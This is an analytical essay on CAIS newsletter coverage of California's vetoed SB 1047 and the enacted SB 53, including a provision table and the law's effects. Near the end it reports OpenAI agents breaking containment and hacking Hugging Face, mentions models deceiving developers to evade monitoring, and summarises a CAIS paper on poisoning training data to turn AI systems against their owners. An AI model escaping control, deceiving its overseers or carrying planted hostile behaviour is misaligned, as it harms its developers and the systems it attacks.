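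The computer scientist Andrew Ng argued in *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source* that the bill wrongly regulated a technology instead of its applications. He thought it was confusing, would have raised costs without making anyone safer, and addressed speculative dangers. He quoted Newsom's demand for empirical evidence with approval. In August, trade groups had similarly objected in NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024) that the bill "regulates model development instead of misuse".

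Mark Surman, president of Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, told Roll Call that he objected to making developers liable for modified copies of their models, an objection CAIS had not addressed in August. He compared such liability to forbidding people to produce raw materials because someone might make something dangerous from them. Mozilla does not fit the newsletter's picture of opponents as industry investors. It favoured AI regulation and thought California could lead on it.

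In *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024), Zoe Lofgren said she wanted a framework based on "empirical data" and thought the federal government should handle the issue. Former House Speaker Nancy Pelosi thanked Newsom for enabling "small entrepreneurs and academia – not big tech – to dominate", according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). Her thanks are hard to reconcile with his veto message, in which he asked for more attention to small models. OpenAI said it looked forward to working with the state on deepfakes, child safety and AI literacy, but did not list catastrophic risk.

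### Pressure or conviction?

A year later, in *AI Safety Newsletter #63*, CAIS gave a different explanation for the veto, writing that Newsom had acted "under pressure from national Democratic leadership and industry lobbying". This time CAIS did not mention the governor's own reasons or that the Action Fund had co-sponsored SB 1047.

Eight House Democrats signed the 15 August letter to Newsom. Government Technology's *Members of U.S. Congress Urge Veto of California AI Bill* called this a rare move into state politics. They argued that methods for measuring AI risks were "still in their infancy", that the bill was skewed towards hypothetical dangers, and that it would harm open-source software and the state's economy. Pelosi called the bill "well-intentioned but ill-informed" in a statement reported in Silicon Republic's *Nancy Pelosi latest to oppose California AI safety bill* (2024).

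"National Democratic leadership" overstates these people's positions in the party. They were all members of California's congressional delegation, and Pelosi, though still very influential, no longer led the party in the House. There is no comparable record of the White House or the party's leaders in Congress asking for a veto.

The industry's campaign is documented too. The California Chamber of Commerce (2024) and its allies asked for a veto on 6 September, complaining of "unrealistic guarantees" and "untenable liability risks". The National Venture Capital Association (2024) did the same on 12 September. The Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024) reported that Facebook and Google together spent nearly $800,000 lobbying the state in the first half of the year. That sum covered dozens of other policies as well as SB 1047, so the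 amount spent on this bill is unknown. More than half a dozen technology executives and investors, including Conway, had each given over $100,000 to Newsom's campaign against his 2021 recall.

How much these people influenced the veto can only be inferred. Transformer's opinion piece *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires* argued that Newsom was unwilling to alienate them because of his presidential ambitions. It noted that Andreessen Horowitz had hired Jason Kinney, a confidant of Newsom's, as a lobbyist, and that Conway owned stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral. These facts show access and a financial interest, but not that either caused the veto. Conway's stakes did not clearly give him a reason to oppose SB 1047, since Anthropic had told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Capitol Weekly described Conway as someone Newsom listens to on technology, but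 said it did not know what effect he might have on AI bills.

The quote that best supports the pressure theory is from Newsom himself, who said SB 1047 was the kind of bill where "it depends on who the last person on the call was" (Los Angeles Times, *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*, 2024). But KQED reported that both sides lobbied his office heavily, and more than 125 figures from the entertainment industry had asked him to sign. Thad Kousser, a political scientist at UC San Diego, offered KQED a less cynical reading, suggesting that officials who could not judge the technical claims may have heard many warnings and decided that a veto was safer.

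Some of the veto message's wording resembles that of the congressional letter. The House members had contrasted hypothetical risks with "demonstrable" ones and called the field's methods immature. Newsom wrote of "demonstrable risks to public safety" and "a technology still in its infancy". These are common phrases, and the overlap may be a coincidence. If it isn't, it suggests that Newsom found the letter's arguments useful, which is equally consistent with persuasion and pressure. But Lofgren wanted to leave the matter to the federal government, and Newsom expressly refused to.

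His record also shows that he was willing to go against the industry. In 2024 he signed a law against "addictive" social media feeds for children, which the Chamber of Progress opposed, and 17 bills on generative AI. A year after the veto he signed SB 53, which the Office of the Governor of California (2025) said built on the report he had called for. Signing SB 53 is the best evidence that he meant it when he wrote that he wanted safety rules with a better empirical basis. But it counts against the argument about small models, because SB 53, like SB 1047, is about frontier developers.

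Some of Newsom's arguments are more credible than others. He probably believed that the bill might hurt innovation and had run ahead of the evidence, since he had raised both concerns in public before the veto. Astral Codex Ten exaggerated when it claimed that everyone who read his letter considered it dishonest. Ng quoted the letter with approval, and Mowshowitz reported that Dean Ball took at least part of it as sincere. The complaint that the bill left out small models looks much more like a justification found after the decision, and CAIS used it to summarize Newsom's reasoning in issue 42. In issue 63, CAIS replaced that explanation with an account of outside pressure. That pressure existed, but nobody has shown that it caused the veto.

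## What lessons did the newsletter draw for SB 53 and later bills?

CAIS does not appear to have published a formal post-mortem on SB 1047 in its newsletter. The nearest thing is issue 63 (September 2025), which covered the passage of SB 53, Wiener's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. CAIS called SB 53 a "weaker sequel" to SB 1047. It thought Newsom was more likely to sign this bill because it required only transparency and relied on recommendations from his own Working Group. CAIS also noted that Anthropic had publicly endorsed SB 53.

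This forecast was about one bill, but it implies some advice for future campaigns. A bill has a better chance if it requires companies to disclose their safety work without prescribing how they do it, and if the governor's experts and a leading developer already agree with it. The forecast proved right when Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047.

### The Working Group and the new bill

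The Working Group published its final report on 17 June 2025. According to *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, a press release from Senator Scott Wiener's office, the group endorsed no particular bill but promoted a "trust, but verify" approach. It argued that AI companies know more than anyone about the risks of their own models, and that policymakers and outside experts need access to that knowledge. It cited as a warning the tobacco companies that concealed what they knew about smoking and lung cancer. It also suggested requiring developers to report harmful incidents, letting users report them voluntarily, and protecting whistleblowers who report a danger even when the company has broken no law.

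Wiener had introduced SB 53 in January. LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) records that the Senate passed an early version 37–0 on 28 May, nearly three weeks before the report came out. Wiener then amended the bill to carry out the group's recommendations. In July, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection strengthened it further. Its analysis for the hearing, *SB 53* (2025), explains that the committee wanted yearly outside audits, but only from 2030, to give the new industry of AI auditors time to grow.

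For a second hearing on SB 53, on 11 September, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the changes made since July "to address opposition concerns". The amendments removed the audits and the whistleblower protection for contractors, cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, and limited the strictest duties to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, up from $100 million. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reported that the weakening followed lobbying by the technology industry. CAIS told its readers that SB 53 was weaker than SB 1047, but did not tell them that the bill had been weakened since July.

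These cuts complicate the claim that SB 53 followed the Working Group. CAIS listed transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protections as the group's priorities but left out independent evaluation, which the group had also emphasised. The revenue threshold went against the group's advice too. The California Chamber of Commerce and two other trade groups pointed this out to the committee, quoting the Working Group's warning that small companies such as China's DeepSeek can build risky models.

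The Assembly passed SB 53 by 59 to 7 on 12 September, and the Senate agreed to the Assembly's changes by 29 to 8 on 13 September. Issue 63 wrongly gave the date as 17 September. The final Senate vote on SB 1047 had been almost the same, 29 to 9. SB 53, the milder bill, did better in the Assembly, but SB 1047 had also passed there comfortably. SB 1047 failed because the governor vetoed it, so CAIS was right to concentrate on what would persuade him.

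The CAIS Action Fund did not sponsor SB 53, so CAIS had no sponsorship of the bill to disclose in issue 63. The sponsors were Encode and Economic Security California Action, which had both co-sponsored SB 1047, and the Secure AI Project. Neither CAIS nor the Action Fund appears in the committee's September list of supporters, although the committee warned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions.

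### The two bills compared

The table compares the final version of SB 1047 with the enacted text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025). Some details of the older bill come from the California Legislature's *SB 1047* and from AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, an entry in a database of AI laws.

| Provision | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | More than 10^26 operations and $100 million in training cost | More than 10^26 operations; the strictest duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue |
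| Safety duties | Take reasonable care to prevent critical harm, with a safety protocol in place before training | Publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and follow it |
| Shutdown | Be able to shut down models under the developer's control | No requirement |
| Release | Forbidden if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No prohibition |
| Outside audits | Yearly from 2026 | None |
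| Liability | The Attorney General could seek damages as well as fines | No new liability for harm |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Whistleblowers | Employees could report violations to the Attorney General or Labor Commissioner | Employees who work on the risk of critical incidents can report violations and serious dangers; contractors are not covered |
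| Maximum fine | 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training, then 30 percent | $1 million per violation |

Issue 63 described most of SB 53 accurately, including its definition of catastrophic risk as a danger of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. But it implied that every frontier developer had to publish a framework and assess catastrophic risks, when only those above the revenue threshold do. Smaller frontier developers have to report critical incidents and publish a few basic facts about each new model, such as its release date, languages and intended uses, but the section on fines does not apply to them. CAIS never mentioned the revenue threshold, so readers could not tell which companies the bill was aimed at.

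CAIS's account also differs from the law in two smaller details. CAIS wrote that every three months, developers would send the state's Office of Emergency Services their assessments of the risks from using models internally. The law requires summaries of those assessments, and allows a company to propose another reasonable schedule. Urgent 24-hour reports don't necessarily go to that office, but to whichever authority suits the incident, such as the police.

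### How much of SB 1047 survived?

SB 53 dropped the central idea of SB 1047, a standard of care that the state could enforce. A large developer now decides for itself what counts as a dangerous capability and which safeguards to use. It could publish a weak framework, follow it and stay within the law. In July, the Assembly committee wanted developers to disclose whether they could shut down their models, but the enacted text does not require even that.

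CAIS still understated the law when it wrote that SB 53 "only implements transparency requirements". A large developer must comply with its framework, and the Attorney General can sue it if it doesn't. A company's promise not to release a model without certain safeguards therefore becomes enforceable. This is close to the binding plans that CAIS had called for in February 2024. In one respect SB 53 is stricter than the final version of SB 1047, because the Attorney General can seek fines when a developer breaks its framework, even if no harm has occurred.

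The promise is not very secure, though. A company can rewrite its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days. The fines are also small. The maximum per violation is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company that makes $500 million a year, and a far smaller share for the largest developers.

SB 53 resembles the approach Anthropic proposed in 2024, but without the liability for developers whose weak plans contributed to a catastrophe. It includes the 15-day reporting deadline that legislators refused Anthropic that year.

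In its letter supporting SB 53, Anthropic contrasted the bill's disclosure rules with "the prescriptive technical mandates that plagued last year's efforts". Anthropic said the bill would formalise what it and many other frontier companies already did, and would keep competition from tempting them to cut back. A company can easily endorse a law that requires little change, so the endorsement may reflect the bill's mildness as much as its political strength. Anthropic had also cautiously approved of the amended SB 1047, which Newsom still vetoed.

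The link to the Working Group is probably the best of the three reasons CAIS gave. Newsom himself had asked for the experts' advice, so a bill based on their report was harder for him to veto. But SB 53 was also much weaker, and one signing isn't enough to tell which difference mattered more.

### Lessons other people drew

After the veto, Dean Ball, a critic of SB 1047, advised its supporters to split the bill into smaller pieces and seek agreement on each one. In advice quoted by Astral Codex Ten, he named audits, whistleblower protections and transparency as possible subjects. SB 53 partly took this approach, keeping the less contentious pieces but in a single bill, along with a plan for CalCompute that again depends on future funding. Ball, who had by then worked as a White House AI adviser, put the chance that Newsom would sign it by the end of September 2025 at roughly 75 percent, according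 to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*.

His approach risks permanently losing provisions that legislators set aside. Ball's own list included outside audits, which were removed from SB 53. Newsom does not seem to oppose audits on principle. Tobey, Carr and Atleson reported in *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (September 2026) that he had signed bills relating to chatbots and independent audits. But a law on AI audits would restore what SB 53 lost only if it required frontier developers to have their safety work checked.

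Some supporters of SB 1047 considered the opposite strategy, an alliance with unions and critics of AI's present harms behind a much broader bill on jobs, disinformation and safety. Ball hoped they would not choose it, because he feared that AI safety would become a general campaign against AI. Part of the alliance did form, and the California Federation of Labor Unions, SEIU California and Mothers Against Media Addiction backed SB 53 alongside AI safety groups such as Redwood Research. But SB 53 was a narrow bill on catastrophic risk. Unions and artists had also backed SB 1047, so a wide coalition can't explain why Newsom vetoed that bill and signed SB 53.

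Other supporters wanted to keep up public pressure, but thousands of calls to the governor's office had not prevented the veto in 2024. Pressure might have helped more in the summer of 2025, when SB 53 was losing provisions and, as Transformer reported, technology companies were "quietly pushing back". The bill had already lost the audits and the larger fines by the time it reached Newsom. CAIS drew no lesson about the period before a bill reaches the governor, although that was when SB 53 lost the most.

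### SB 53 as law

SB 53 took effect at the start of 2026. Newsom had called it a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Two other states have since passed similar laws. *Regulating the Frontier*, an October 2026 report from the American Enterprise Institute, covers frontier AI laws enacted in California, New York and Illinois.

New York's legislature had already passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act when Newsom decided on SB 53. The version it passed was tougher than SB 53, with a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. MultiState (2025) expected Newsom's signature to make it politically easier for New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, to sign the act. It also noted that she could ask for amendments to bring the act closer to California's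 law, which would help answer the complaint that states were creating a patchwork of rules.

Opponents of state regulation use that complaint to argue for a federal law that would override state laws. In issue 63, CAIS reported that Senator Ted Cruz had narrowly failed to get a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws through Congress and had since revived the idea. It warned of a possible conflict between California and the federal government. SB 53 addresses part of this problem. It does not apply where federal law overrides it, and the Office of Emergency Services can let developers follow federal incident reporting rules instead if those rules are roughly as strict or stricter.

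It is unclear whether the Attorney General has brought any case under SB 53. Incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law, and the first official summary of them is not due until January 2027. In the best-known test of the law so far, OpenAI agents broke out of containment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). The state said the incident did not meet the threshold for a report. Wiener said Newsom should have accepted the original bill.

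The law's definitions help explain the gap. Losing control of a model, or having its weights stolen, counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death, bodily injury, or harm on a catastrophic scale. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring can count without hurting anyone, but only if it does so outside a test and materially increases catastrophic risk. The July 2025 version also counted loss of control that damaged property, so it might have covered the Hugging Face hack.

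The Carnegie Endowment's report *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), whose writers include the Working Group's co-leader Tino Cuéllar, presents SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later rules. This is the main argument for starting with a mild law, but it is weakened by the fact that developers do not have to report most near misses, which can reveal a danger before anyone is hurt. *Trust but Verify* concludes that California needs to strengthen outside evaluation and make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. SB 1047 had tried to secure both, through yearly audits and 72-hour reports.

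The whistleblower rules leave another gap. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticised late amendments that narrowed who qualified. SB 53 does not protect outside testers hired to look for dangerous behaviour, who may be among the first to find it. Issue 63 correctly explained that the new protections covered only employees working on critical risks, and that existing law protected other employees who reported violations. It did not mention that the bill had covered contractors until September.

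The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) has also promoted ways of restraining AI development that do not depend on legislation. In issue 74 of its *AI Safety Newsletter*, from June 2026, it presented its own paper on "deterrence by betrayal". In the paper, CAIS argues that rivals can secretly turn an AI system against its owners, for example by planting poisoned text online for developers to train on, and that fear of this could make governments and companies more cautious. Such deterrence would not require a governor's signature, but it would not give the public a right to see a company's safety plan.
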